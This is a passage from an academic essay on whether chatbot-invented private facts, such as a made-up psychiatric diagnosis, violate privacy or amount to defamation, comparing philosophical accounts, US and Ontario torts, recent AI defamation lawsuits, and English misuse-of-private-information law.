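A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which software uses a real person's face, body or voice to depict something that never happened. Like case C, it can appear to reveal a private matter when nobody has discovered anything. In *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual’s Moral Right to Privacy?*, Lundgren (2025) connects deepfakes to the wider question of whether spreading or using false information can violate that right. The answer usually depends on which theory of privacy one prefers, so he argues from premises that every theory has to accept.

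One such premise might be that privacy protects something about the particular person. Koplin and Bhatia (2026) rely on this idea in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*. The software can only put a face on existing footage or generate a body from patterns in its training data, so the result contains no information about what the victim looks like undressed, even though, as they note, some victims feel others have seen them naked. The result is convincing because human bodies are broadly alike, and telling people that someone probably has nipples doesn't violate that person's privacy.

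Koplin and Bhatia still think making such images is wrong, even for private use. A realistic image can distort how the viewer sees the person much more than a fantasy would, and many people find it devastating to learn that others are looking at such images of them. But Koplin and Bhatia don't want to call making them a privacy violation, partly because that would encourage the belief that the images show the victim's real body, which is what "nudify" apps pretend to offer.

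Much of this applies to text. The diagnosis in case C comes from patterns in writing about other people and contains nothing particular to Dana. The warning also applies, because if Dana complains that a chatbot has violated her medical privacy, her colleagues may conclude that it leaked a real diagnosis. The comparison with nipples is less helpful. Almost everyone has nipples, but few people have bipolar disorder, so the claim about Dana is still specific.

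Images and text also differ in how they do harm. A sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows that it is fake. An invented diagnosis does much less harm once the employer learns that the chatbot made it up, although some suspicion may remain. But a viewer may recognise a deepfake as a fantasy, while the employer asked the chatbot for information and is likely to believe the answer.

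### Authority over one's identity

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, tries to identify a wrong that doesn't depend on causing harm or revealing anything. He starts from an example by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which someone uses a person's public photos to make a pornographic deepfake that nobody else can ever see or hear about. Kirkpatrick thinks this still wrongs the person, much as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner even if he damages nothing. He acknowledges that some people don't share this intuition, and his account is meant for those who do.

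Kirkpatrick explains this by arguing that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their face, voice and other identifying features. A deepfake uses these features to create a performance that the person never gave. He compares it to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. The sum is correct, but B has still wronged A, because only A had the authority to sign. For the same reason, he thinks that a deepfake wrongs a pornographic actor even if it reproduces, frame by frame, a scene that the actor performed and agreed to publish.

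If inventing a private fact is like forging a cheque, the invention could be morally wrong even when it happens to be true, since a correct amount doesn't excuse the forger. But Kirkpatrick's account excludes most of what chatbots write about people, because it covers simulation and not depiction. A painter who copies a celebrity's photo, or an animator who draws a rude caricature of a politician, depicts the person and needs no permission. The artist interprets the subject, and nobody takes the result for something the subject did. Deepfake software, by contrast, processes the subject's own features to simulate their presence.

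"Dana has bipolar disorder" is a depiction by this standard, because it uses neither her face nor her voice and isn't presented as something she said or did. An invented quotation comes closer to simulation. If the chatbot writes that Dana told an interviewer, "I have lived with bipolar disorder for years", it attributes to her a disclosure she never made, which is more like forging her signature. Extending Kirkpatrick's account to invented quotations would take further argument, because the specific right he defends concerns biometric features. His reason for permitting depictions doesn't fit chatbots perfectly either, since he stresses the artist's own skill and labour.

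Another account that Kirkpatrick discusses applies more easily to text. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which someone can do by spreading deliberately false representations of them. Kirkpatrick objects that this can't explain what is wrong with a deepfake that nobody else sees. The objection matters less for Dana, whose employer reads the answer, though it would matter in Holmen's case, where he was apparently the only reader. The greater difficulty is that Story and Jenkins describe representations that are deliberately false. A person who makes a deepfake knows that the scene never happened, but in case C nobody decided to say anything false about Dana.

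### Who wrongs Dana

The employer is the most obvious candidate for having wronged her, at least if they had no legitimate reason to ask about her health. Munch's right against wrongful inquiry and the idea of an attempted violation both support this view, even though the model had nothing to find.

A principle that Munch and Mainz take from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger supports treating the employer alike in all five cases. The principle is that people's duties must depend on facts they can in principle find out. Otherwise, people acting in good faith can do wrong through mistakes they couldn't avoid. The employer can easily follow a duty not to ask about Dana's health. But a duty not to receive leaked diagnoses that still allowed receiving invented ones would be useless, because the employer usually can't tell which are which.

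The developer can find out more, but it had no interest in Dana and probably didn't know she existed, so it wasn't trying to violate her privacy. However, Schneider mentions that people can be blamed for attempts either because they had a blameworthy state of mind or because they created an unreasonable risk. The second reason could apply to a developer that lets its model answer questions about private people's health, knowing that some of the answers will be true.

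Suppose a clerk has a drawer of real medical files mixed with practice forms, on which trainees have written made-up diagnoses next to real names. He reads entries aloud to visitors without checking which kind they are. When he reads a practice form, he reveals nothing, but he is still careless with the named person's privacy because the entry could have been real. Dana can make the same complaint in case C if the model might have produced a real record or a well-founded inference about her. If the developer had removed all such information and the model could only guess, the risk to her privacy would be much smaller, and she would mainly be complaining about inaccuracy.

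Blaming the model itself is harder. If the kind of wrong Kirkpatrick describes is a broken obligation, a model can commit it only if it has obligations. An attempt requires an intention, and a model that continues a text with a plausible diagnosis probably doesn't intend to expose anyone. Dana may still have someone to blame, because people can be responsible for what they ask a machine to do and for the risks they take in offering it to others.

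Sometimes the user is innocent too. The people who called strangers while looking for a locksmith weren't prying into anyone's life, and neither is an employer who asks only where Dana used to work and is also given a diagnosis. The employer might still wrong her later by acting on the diagnosis or repeating it, but if anyone is to blame for its being in the answer, it is the developer. Google told Cuthbertson that it has safeguards against showing personal content and tools for requesting its removal. The person who received the unwanted calls had submitted such a request and got no reply.

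## Privacy and defamation claims in North American law

To sue over case C, where the chatbot invented her diagnosis, Dana would have to base her claim on a recognised tort, a civil wrong for which courts award compensation. In most of the United States and in Ontario, the obvious candidates are four privacy torts and defamation. The best-known lawsuits over false chatbot answers rely on defamation, although the privacy torts sound closer to her complaint.

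### Four torts and one employer

In 1960 the American scholar William Prosser sorted several hundred privacy cases into four torts. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, later adopted them in roughly this form:

- Intrusion upon seclusion is intentionally intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.
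- Appropriation is using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit.
- Public disclosure of private facts is giving publicity to someone's private life, if this would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate interest in the matter.
- False light is giving publicity to a matter that presents someone falsely, if a reasonable person would find this highly offensive and the defendant knew the matter was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

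Intrusion does not require publication. A landlord who hides a microphone in a tenant's bedroom commits it even if nobody else ever hears the recording. But the defendant must intrude into something, and in case C neither the employer nor the chatbot opened a file, read a letter or listened at a door. The tort is therefore narrower than Munch's right against wrongful inquiry, which the employer may have violated just by asking. Both cover mistaken records, however. A hacker who opens a patient's file has intruded even if the diagnosis in it is wrong.

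Appropriation fits poorly because it mostly covers people who use someone else's identity for their own benefit, such as by putting a stranger's face in an advertisement. A chatbot that repeats Dana's name because the employer typed it isn't exploiting the name's value.

The Restatement's definition of public disclosure doesn't contain the word "true", but American courts generally limit the tort to true facts and leave false ones to false light and defamation. That rules out a public disclosure claim in case C. Such a claim is more promising in case D, where the invented diagnosis happens to be right. The definition doesn't depend on how the defendant came by the fact, so a correct guess might qualify.

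False light is the only one of the four privacy torts meant for false statements, and a newspaper that knowingly printed an invented diagnosis would probably be liable for it. Dana's claim is harder because false light requires publicity, and in case C only the employer read the answer. According to the Restatement's commentary, publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is bound to become public knowledge. Telling one person or a small group isn't enough.

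Dana could argue that separate answers to different users add up to publicity. A chatbot that tells 10,000 users the same falsehood has reached as many people as a local newspaper, and it would be odd to excuse it because each of them read it alone. But perhaps only three people will ever ask a chatbot about Dana's health, and because the output is partly random, it may name a different illness each time. The publicity requirement is therefore easier to meet for people whom many users ask about, even though one employer's false belief can harm Dana more than 10,000 strangers' false beliefs would harm a celebrity.

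Some courts have relaxed the publicity requirement. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), an Illinois appeals court considered a woman's claim that her employer's nurse had told her colleagues about her mastectomy. The court accepted that disclosure to a small group can be enough if the plaintiff has a special relationship with its members. Dana could argue that she has such a relationship with a prospective employer, although a single reader is an even smaller audience and the information disclosed in *Miller* was true.

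She would then have to prove fault. Nobody at the company that developed the chatbot knew what it had written about her, so nobody knew it was false. She could more realistically argue recklessness, but that usually requires that somebody seriously doubted the statement, and knowing that models make mistakes in general may not be enough.

### Why some states reject false light

The highest courts of several states, including Texas, Colorado and Florida, have refused to recognise false light, mainly because it largely duplicates defamation and lacks some of defamation law's protections for free speech. Publishers can usually tell which statements would damage a reputation, but they have more difficulty predicting which harmless-looking errors a jury will find highly offensive.

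In the Florida case *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008), a newsletter had reported that Edith Rapp, who was Jewish, had accepted Christian beliefs, and she said this was untrue. The court rejected false light as a cause of action, but held that a statement can be defamatory if it lowers someone in the eyes of a "substantial and respectable minority" of the community. Rapp could therefore base a defamation claim on how other Jews would see her, even if most Floridians thought no less of a convert. This rule extends defamation to some invented private facts that it would otherwise miss, but only where such a minority would disapprove.

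### Ontario's version

Ontario's Superior Court, by contrast, first recognised false light in late 2019, in the divorce case *Yenovkian v. Gulian* (Thompson and Bacal, 2020, *Four of a kind*). The husband had run an online campaign falsely accusing his wife of kidnapping, forgery, fraud, and abusing and drugging their children. He had also published true private details, including videos of her home and accounts of visits with the children.

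The court adopted the same test as the Restatement. It added that the statement doesn't have to be defamatory, because the wrong is presenting people "not worse than they are, but as other than they are". By that reasoning, a false and widely published claim that Dana was having fertility treatment could qualify if a reasonable person would find the publicity highly offensive.

The judge awarded C$100,000 for false light and public disclosure of private facts together, and did not apply Ontario's C$20,000 cap for intrusion. Because she combined the two torts, she didn't have to separate the harm caused by lies from the harm caused by true statements. This approach would help victims of a chatbot whose answer mixes a real address with an invented illness. But the decision came from a trial court, and nobody appeared for the husband. Thompson and Bacal point out that the court therefore heard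 no argument about which defamation defences should also apply to false light.

The husband had also sent his accusations directly to his wife's friends and colleagues, so there was no doubt that he had published them and meant to hurt her. A developer whose chatbot misinforms one employer is in a very different position, and it is hard to predict from *Yenovkian* how an Ontario court would treat that developer.

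### Defamation needs only one reader

Defamation does not require a wide audience. A Delaware judge's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists five elements: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Publication means only that somebody other than the plaintiff received the statement, so a statement that reached only Dana's employer would meet this requirement. Holmen might have failed even this test, because he was apparently the only reader of the murder story until he publicised it.

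American constitutional law also requires plaintiffs to prove fault, at least where the statement concerns a matter of public interest. A private person must normally show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Canadian plaintiffs don't have to prove fault. They must show that the words referred to them, reached someone else and would lower their reputation in a reasonable person's eyes. The defendant must then establish a defence such as truth.

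Defamation, unlike invasion of privacy, requires harm to reputation. Under the Restatement, a statement can harm a reputation by lowering the community's opinion of someone or by deterring others from dealing with them. Its commentary gives disease and insanity as examples of the second kind. A false diagnosis of bipolar disorder might therefore be defamatory, although Dana would have to argue that people avoid those who have it. A false claim that she has a sexually transmitted disease would be easier to sue over, because many states presume harm from that accusation.

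Other invented private facts fall almost entirely outside defamation. If a chatbot tells Dana's colleagues that she has had a miscarriage or is recovering from breast cancer, they may sympathise with her, but they won't think less of her. False light would cover her objection to their sympathy, but only if the claim reached a larger audience. An invented condition of this kind can therefore fall outside both torts when the chatbot tells only one person.

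An invented debt is more likely to count as defamatory, because a false claim of insolvency can ruin a business. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency told five subscribers that a building company had filed for bankruptcy, after an agency employee attributed a former worker's petition to the company. The US Supreme Court allowed damages without proof of actual loss or actual malice, partly because the report wasn't a matter of public concern. Dana's health isn't a matter of public concern either, so she may face fewer constitutional obstacles than the well-known people who have sued AI companies so far.

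### Whether readers take the answer as fact

Three American lawsuits have tested these rules on language models. Mark Walters, the radio host accused of embezzlement in ChatGPT's output, lost in Georgia in May 2025 at summary judgment, where a court decides a case on the evidence without a trial. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape, a criminal record, a career in the adult film industry and the abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his case in July 2026. In September, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let James Keene continue with most of his claim over Google's AI Overviews.

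The last two rulings are preliminary, and neither judge has found Google liable. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard is particularly lenient because the plaintiff needs only a possible route to winning, while federal courts require a plausible one.

The central dispute is whether readers would take the output as fact. In Walters's case, the journalist Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, had received repeated disclaimers, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he worked out that the accusation against Walters was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not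 have understood the output to state "actual facts". It also relied on his admission that he hadn't believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

Google made a similar argument about Keene in a January 2026 brief, which contended that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews convey facts because of the attached disclaimers (Mealey's *Google* (2026)). Durkin rejected this for now, in a ruling that Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length. Keene's lawyers had run test searches that displayed no disclaimer, so whether users saw one is a question of evidence. Durkin also thought that someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants factual information, while Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and received several signs that it was unreliable.

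Google also argued that users could check the linked Wikipedia article. Durkin replied that a citation makes a claim look already verified, and that many users who have no reason to doubt it won't click the link. This reasoning would help Dana if the chatbot had cited a page about her.

Her case falls somewhere between Riehl's and Keene's. The employer used a chatbot that may have carried a small-print disclaimer about mistakes, but the employer had no earlier experience of false answers and received no warning about this one. Many chatbots now also search the web, so Durkin's contrast between a search and a request to a chatbot is weaker than it was when Riehl wrote his prompt in 2023. In Delaware, it might not matter whether the employer believed the diagnosis. Adams notes that the state's law requires only that a reader would understand a statement as defamatory, not that the reader believe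 it.

Goldman observes that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Disclaimers shouldn't be enough on their own. An effective warning would stop the employer from believing the diagnosis, leaving little harm to compensate. If employers routinely ignore the warning, its presence is very weak evidence of how a reasonable reader understands the answer.

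### Who read it

Defamation requires that a false statement reach at least one other person, and Starbuck's case shows how hard even that can be to prove. He says two people approached him about claims they had got from Google's AI, but he hasn't named them. He also relies on output from the AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't rely on this output while alleging that its product constantly produces falsehoods.

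Adams accepted the figure at this stage because it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and reported the number correctly. But the figure is very weak evidence and may well be another invention. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of what it told other people, and a model would be expected to produce a precise number if a user asked for one.

Google's records could provide better evidence, since a court can order the company to search its logs. But that would happen in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, which comes after a motion to dismiss. Dana would first have to learn that the answer existed, whereas Starbuck and Keene could find answers about themselves by searching for their own names.

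### Fault without an author

Fault usually depends on what a writer or editor knew, but nobody wrote or read these AI-generated statements before they appeared. Adams notes that when the defendant is an organisation, a public figure must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. How this rule applies to a language model is unsettled. The responsible people could be the engineers, the staff who handle complaints or the lawyers who received Starbuck's letters.

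Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes hallucinate. The Georgia court thought accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, since no developer could then offer a language model. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure, and the court agreed. It found no actual malice, because OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. Walters hadn't challenged OpenAI's expert witness on this point. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

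The court also considered negligence and found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Goldman warns that judging care by industry practice favours OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice itself. Dana, as a private person, could make a narrower argument than Walters did, that letting a chatbot diagnose private individuals is careless when developers can train models to decline such questions. She wouldn't have to argue that releasing a fallible chatbot is careless in itself, but she would still need an expert to show that such training was practicable at the time.

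Notice makes fault much easier to argue, because a company that has received a complaint can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. Starbuck alerted Google publicly in December 2023, when its earlier chatbot, Bard, connected him with a white supremacist. He corresponded with a Google employee, then wrote to the company twice in July and August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those letters. The letters are not before the court, so it isn't clear which falsehoods they identified. Adams held that they could support a finding of actual malice if the right people received the warnings and then did nothing.

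She also gave some weight to the allegation that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like Starbuck, because courts don't yet know whether such a system can examine its own design. As with the number of users, there is little reason to think the model had any information about this. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar false claim by its chatbot, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped that case.

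Keene complained three times between May and the summer of 2025, and says Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error. In an amended complaint of 14 October 2026, he alleges that false statements continued until late September. He must prove actual malice because he is a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who counts as public only in connection with a particular subject. According to Bot Mutiny, Google had not responded by mid-October. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and apparently $250 million later in it.

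The newer statements are closer to the truth. Keene pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs in 1997, and the authorities later expunged the conviction after he helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer. One Overview allegedly said he was serving life for murdering three women, but a later one called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Durkin had already excluded the statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene has told his story in a memoir. For someone who hadn't, an accurate answer about an expunged conviction could be more intrusive than an absurd one about murder, and defamation law would offer less protection against it.

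Notice is also less useful for a system that generates new text for every question than for a web page. Google can delete a page, but blocking one sentence about Keene doesn't stop the model from producing a different falsehood when asked another question. A company might have to block a whole topic, or stop the model from discussing the person at all. Adams didn't require Starbuck to explain how Google should have fixed the problem, but a court that reaches a verdict will probably have to consider that question.

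### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. This is why people generally can't sue a search engine for linking to a defamatory page. The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself creates or helps to develop.

An AI's invention is the clearest example of content that nobody else provided. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content provided by others, offers no protection for AI-generated content. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case. It disputed only damages, publication and actual malice, and accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI's output can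 be defamatory.

In *Bouck*, a case about social media advertising, a court similarly let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this ruling also came on a motion to dismiss and doesn't bind other courts, and that the appeals court may never confirm it.

The law is less clear when a model reproduces existing material. If the chatbot copies Dana's entry from the leaked patient list, its developer could argue that the information came from someone else. The developer could not argue this in case C. Section 230 might therefore protect a company better when its model repeats a real medical record than when it invents one. A court could avoid this result by treating the selection of material for an answer as the company's own contribution, especially if the answer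 rewords the source.

### Why privacy claims are missing

Starbuck's and Keene's complaints each contain a single claim, for defamation per se, in which the law presumes damage because the accusation is so serious. Neither man had much reason to add a false light claim, because accusations of rape and murder damage anyone's reputation, and as public figures both would have to prove actual malice under either tort. The law firm Benesch suggests false light as an alternative for plaintiffs who can't easily meet the requirements of defamation, which describes Dana better than it describes either man.

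Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, would be one of the better places to bring a false light claim. In *West v. Media General Convergence* (2001), the state's supreme court recognised false light and held that a private person need only prove negligence if the matter is of private concern. Adams cites the same decision for the rule that emotional distress can count as damage in a Tennessee defamation case. But Dana would still have to show publicity.

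Some plaintiffs sue for defamation over complaints that sound much more like privacy complaints. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a January 2026 class action against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. A woman alleges that Grok turned photos she had posted into sexualised deepfakes. She claims the images defamed her by giving the false impression that somebody had really photographed her in a revealing way. Her claim therefore depends on what viewers believed, which makes this approach difficult to apply to images that everyone recognises as fake.

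Another possible test is the California case of the woman whose stalker allegedly used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her. According to Bloomberg Government, she describes the reports in her complaint as "authoritative-seeming" and alleges that he could not otherwise have produced so many so quickly. If he sent them to people she knew, as she alleges, his conduct resembles the husband's in *Yenovkian*, and a false light claim against him fits well. The claim fits OpenAI less well because its model wrote the reports but sent them only to him.

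Suing can also force a plaintiff to give up the privacy she wants to protect. To win in defamation or false light, Dana would have to say publicly that she doesn't have bipolar disorder, and the developer could demand her medical records to check. If the records showed treatment for depression, she might have to disclose that illness to disprove the bipolar claim. In case D she couldn't honestly bring either claim and would have to sue for public disclosure, which requires a much larger audience. English courts avoid much of this difficulty by treating the truth of private information as largely irrelevant.

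## False private information in English and European law

In England, Dana could sue over the chatbot's diagnosis without telling the court whether it is correct. She would rely on misuse of private information, a tort that grew out of breach of confidence. Breach of confidence was an action against people who betrayed secrets, and it usually depended on a relationship of trust, such as that between doctor and patient. By 2004, judges had extended it to strangers who publish information they should know is private, and the extension became a separate tort.

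Courts decide these claims in two stages, as the UK Supreme Court's *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)* (2022) explains. They first ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. This depends on what a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities would feel in the claimant's position, given circumstances such as what she was doing, where, and how publication affects her. If she had such an expectation, the court weighs her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights against the publisher's freedom of expression under Article 10.

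Neither stage requires the wide publicity that would be Dana's main obstacle in an American false light claim. In the High Court case *Joseph Alexander Mullen v Oliver Lyles* (2025), an events organiser sued over two messages and a call in which the defendant allegedly told two of the organiser's business associates that he had committed a sexual assault. The organiser denied the assault. The defendant argued that telling two people could not unjustifiably interfere with anyone's privacy. A junior judge dismissed the privacy claim for other reasons, but counted the small audience against it. On appeal, Mr Justice Fordham restored the claim, allowing it to go to trial. A small audience may therefore weaken a claim, but it doesn't automatically defeat it.

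The English tort of misuse of private information could fill the gap that American law leaves when a chatbot falsely tells just one colleague that Dana has had a miscarriage. English defamation law wouldn't help her either, since it requires serious harm to reputation. But a miscarriage is plainly a private matter, so she might succeed in a claim for misuse.

### How truth became irrelevant

English judges have not always protected false information. *Interbrew v Financial Times* (2002) concerned a source who had passed on false information. According to Gittes (2025), in *An Analysis of the Theoretical Underpinnings of Privacy and Reputation*, the court took the view that the law of confidence doesn't protect falsehoods.

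The leading authority for the opposite rule is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006), or *McKennitt v Ash*. Loreena McKennitt, a Canadian folk musician who guarded her private life, sued her former friend Niema Ash over a book about their friendship. Ash wrote about McKennitt's health and her grief for her fiancé, and spent the last forty pages on a dispute over £30,000 that McKennitt had put towards a house. The trial judge found that nearly everything Ash said against McKennitt in those pages was untrue. Ash had insisted at trial that the whole book was true, but her lawyer argued on appeal that its falsity was a complete defence to a privacy claim.

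The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, which would have let Ash escape liability by relying on her own false statements. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that the question is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false". He considered *Interbrew* an entirely different kind of case.

In 2022, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the rule that the tort of misuse of private information protects private life whether or not the information is true. The case concerned a businessman who had sued Bloomberg for reporting that he was under criminal investigation. But the investigation was real, and the justices didn't hear the point argued because Bloomberg had conceded that truth was irrelevant to liability.

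*McKennitt* is also an imperfect precedent for case C, because Ash's book mixed true and false claims. It makes sense to protect the whole mixture when nobody can easily separate the true claims from the false ones. A better precedent is *P v Quigley* (2008), in which a couple stopped the online publication of a novella that showed them, thinly disguised, in sexual activities that the writer had made up. Mr Justice Eady held that publishing it would be an unacceptable intrusion into an intimate part of their lives.

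In his *Mullen* ruling, Fordham wrote that information about someone's physical or mental health is private by nature, whether or not the person has the condition, because the subject is "none of anybody else's business". On this reasoning, Dana has the same claim whether the chatbot's invention is false (case C) or happens to be true (case D), and she doesn't have to tell anyone which it is.

Fordham also warned against turning the principle into a rigid rule. Truth can matter when a court considers the circumstances at the first stage, and it often matters when a publisher claims that a story was in the public interest. In *Mosley v News Group Newspapers* (2008), a newspaper reported that a sex party had a Nazi theme, and the judge had to decide whether that was true before he could balance the two sides' rights. A developer would struggle to claim a public interest in a private job applicant's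 health, so this exception is unlikely to affect Dana. The exception matters more for accusations of crime, where witnesses and victims need to speak truthfully.

### Why claimants need not deny the story

The best reason for the rule is that a claimant who had to confirm or deny a story would lose some of the privacy she was suing to protect. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, gives the example of a gay teenager from a conservative religious community whom someone threatens to out. If suing required him to say whether he was gay, a court order hiding his name from the public would do little to protect him from his parents.

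The same problem arises outside court. In *XJA v News Group* (2010), a celebrity argued that a story about his private life was false, but that saying nothing would expose his family to speculation and denying it would attract more attention. In *Cooper v Turrell* (2011), the defendant had published the false claim that a chief executive had a brain tumour. To correct the story, the executive felt compelled to explain to his board and clients the health problems he did have. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving ‘Souls’?*, uses both cases to show that a false claim can be as intrusive as a true one. She adds that the rule spares judges from deciding what is true in urgent hearings, before they have seen all the evidence.

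Keren-Paz also makes the conceptual argument that if a subject is private, so is every possible claim about it. He compares the subject to a gene and the claims to alleles, the different forms that a gene can take. Dana's mental health is a private subject, so "Dana has bipolar disorder", "Dana has depression" and "Dana has never been ill" are all private information, although they can't all be true.

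This resembles Le Morvan's propositional privacy, which seemed too broad because wondering about a colleague's health would reduce it. The English tort avoids that result because it concerns what people do with information and covers only serious interferences. Dana also doesn't have to show that anyone learned something true about her. Philosophers who think only truths can reduce privacy could therefore accept the English rule, provided they also accept, as Hernández does, that someone can violate the right to privacy without causing a loss of privacy.

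French courts reached a similar position earlier. In 1984, a Paris court awarded the actress Brigitte Bardot damages against the magazine *Ici Paris* for falsely reporting that she had attempted suicide. In *Defamation and False Privacy, some thoughts*, the barrister Hugh Tomlinson cites this case and argues that French law strongly influenced the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Standard Verlags v Austria* (2009), that court considered newspaper rumours that the Austrian president's wife was about to leave him. Although the allegations, which included adultery, were defamatory and apparently largely false, the court treated their publication as an unjustified interference with private life.

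### The footballer with no secret

The legal writer Paul Stanley objects that if a newspaper falsely calls a footballer gay, the footballer can hardly have a reasonable expectation of privacy in his homosexuality, since he isn't homosexual. Alec Barinholtz, writing about the American false light tort, similarly finds it absurd that people could intend to keep secret a false fact they have never heard of. Gittes, who reports both objections, sees a clear tension in the idea of misusing information about a part of someone's life that doesn't exist.

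Stanley's objection depends on describing the private matter very narrowly. The footballer has no homosexuality to conceal, but he can reasonably expect newspapers not to discuss his sexuality. Denying him a privacy claim would also harm gay footballers, because if only they could sue for privacy over such a story, suing would confirm it.

Barinholtz's objection has less force in England because the test is objective and doesn't depend on what a claimant intends to hide. A woman who doesn't know she carries a gene for a serious disease can't intend to keep it secret, but a laboratory that told her employer about it would surely still invade her privacy.

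The two replies show that the law has good reasons to give the footballer a remedy, and that a remedy in privacy may suit him better than one in defamation, but not that he has lost privacy in the philosophers' sense. To win in defamation, he would have to argue that being called gay lowers him in the eyes of right-thinking people. Keren-Paz points out that a court that agreed would be endorsing the prejudice.

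### Early injunctions and the defence of truth

The most serious practical worry is that claimants will use privacy law to avoid defamation law's protections for free speech. Under *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891), a court will not stop an alleged libel before trial if the defendant intends to prove it true, unless that defence is clearly hopeless. One justification is that a judgment and damages can repair a reputation later. Privacy is harder to restore, so courts grant injunctions before trial more readily in privacy cases.

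Suppose a newspaper plans to report that a politician has had an affair, and he says the story is false. If he sues in defamation, the newspaper can normally publish the story and defend it at trial, where truth would be a complete defence. If he sues in privacy, he may be able to stop the story without proving that it is false, and at trial the newspaper would have to show a public interest in it. The legal scholar Patrick O'Callaghan warns that injunctions like the one in *Quigley* could prohibit "an astonishingly wide range of information".

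In *McKennitt*, the Court of Appeal said that a court may treat a privacy claim as an abuse of process if the nub of the complaint is that the allegations are false and the claimant has chosen privacy law to avoid the rules of defamation. Gittes doubts that judges can apply this consistently. In *Terry v Persons Unknown* (2010), Mr Justice Tugendhat refused an injunction after finding that the nub of the claim was reputation. But *McKennitt* refers to falsity, and privacy law now also protects reputation, so neither test seems to separate privacy from defamation cleanly.

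In *Terry*, Tugendhat saw no difficulty with privacy claims over involuntary matters such as disease, because the claimant's main complaint is unlikely to be about reputation, even if the statement is defamatory. The difficult cases concern conduct that is voluntary and discreditable but not seriously unlawful, such as an affair. Tomlinson gives the example of a newspaper that threatens to report that a man has a brain tumour, and syphilis caught from a prostitute. On Tugendhat's approach, the man might be able to sue in privacy over the tumour whether or not he had one, but over the syphilis only if he had it. Tomlinson doubts that the distinction should matter.

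An invented diagnosis of bipolar disorder falls on the easier side of this line. Early injunctions are also less worrying against a chatbot than against a newspaper. An order stopping a developer's model from making claims about Dana's health would suppress little that the public needs to hear, although it might be technically hard to obey.

Truth could matter again when a court considers damages. If Dana seeks compensation for harm to her reputation, the developer may object that a person who really has the illness would be claiming for a reputation she doesn't deserve. In *The Data Brief*, barristers at 5 Essex Chambers read the Supreme Court's decision in *ZXC* as a hint that such damages might be available whether or not the information is true, which they think would make the tort a clear rival to defamation.

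### Information that nobody obtained

A chatbot's invention tests the English rule in a new way. The name "misuse of private information" suggests that the information exists before someone misuses it. In most cases a friend, a source or a photographer has obtained it, but in case C nobody obtained anything about Dana. John Hartshorne, who criticizes the rule on false information, argues that the real complaint in such cases is that someone *created* a falsehood, which sounds much more like defamation.

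*Quigley* suggests that this objection doesn't defeat the claim, because that writer also made up the sexual activities, as did whoever started the story of Bardot's suicide attempt. If a human writer can't avoid liability by inventing a story, it would be strange to let a company avoid it because its software invented one.

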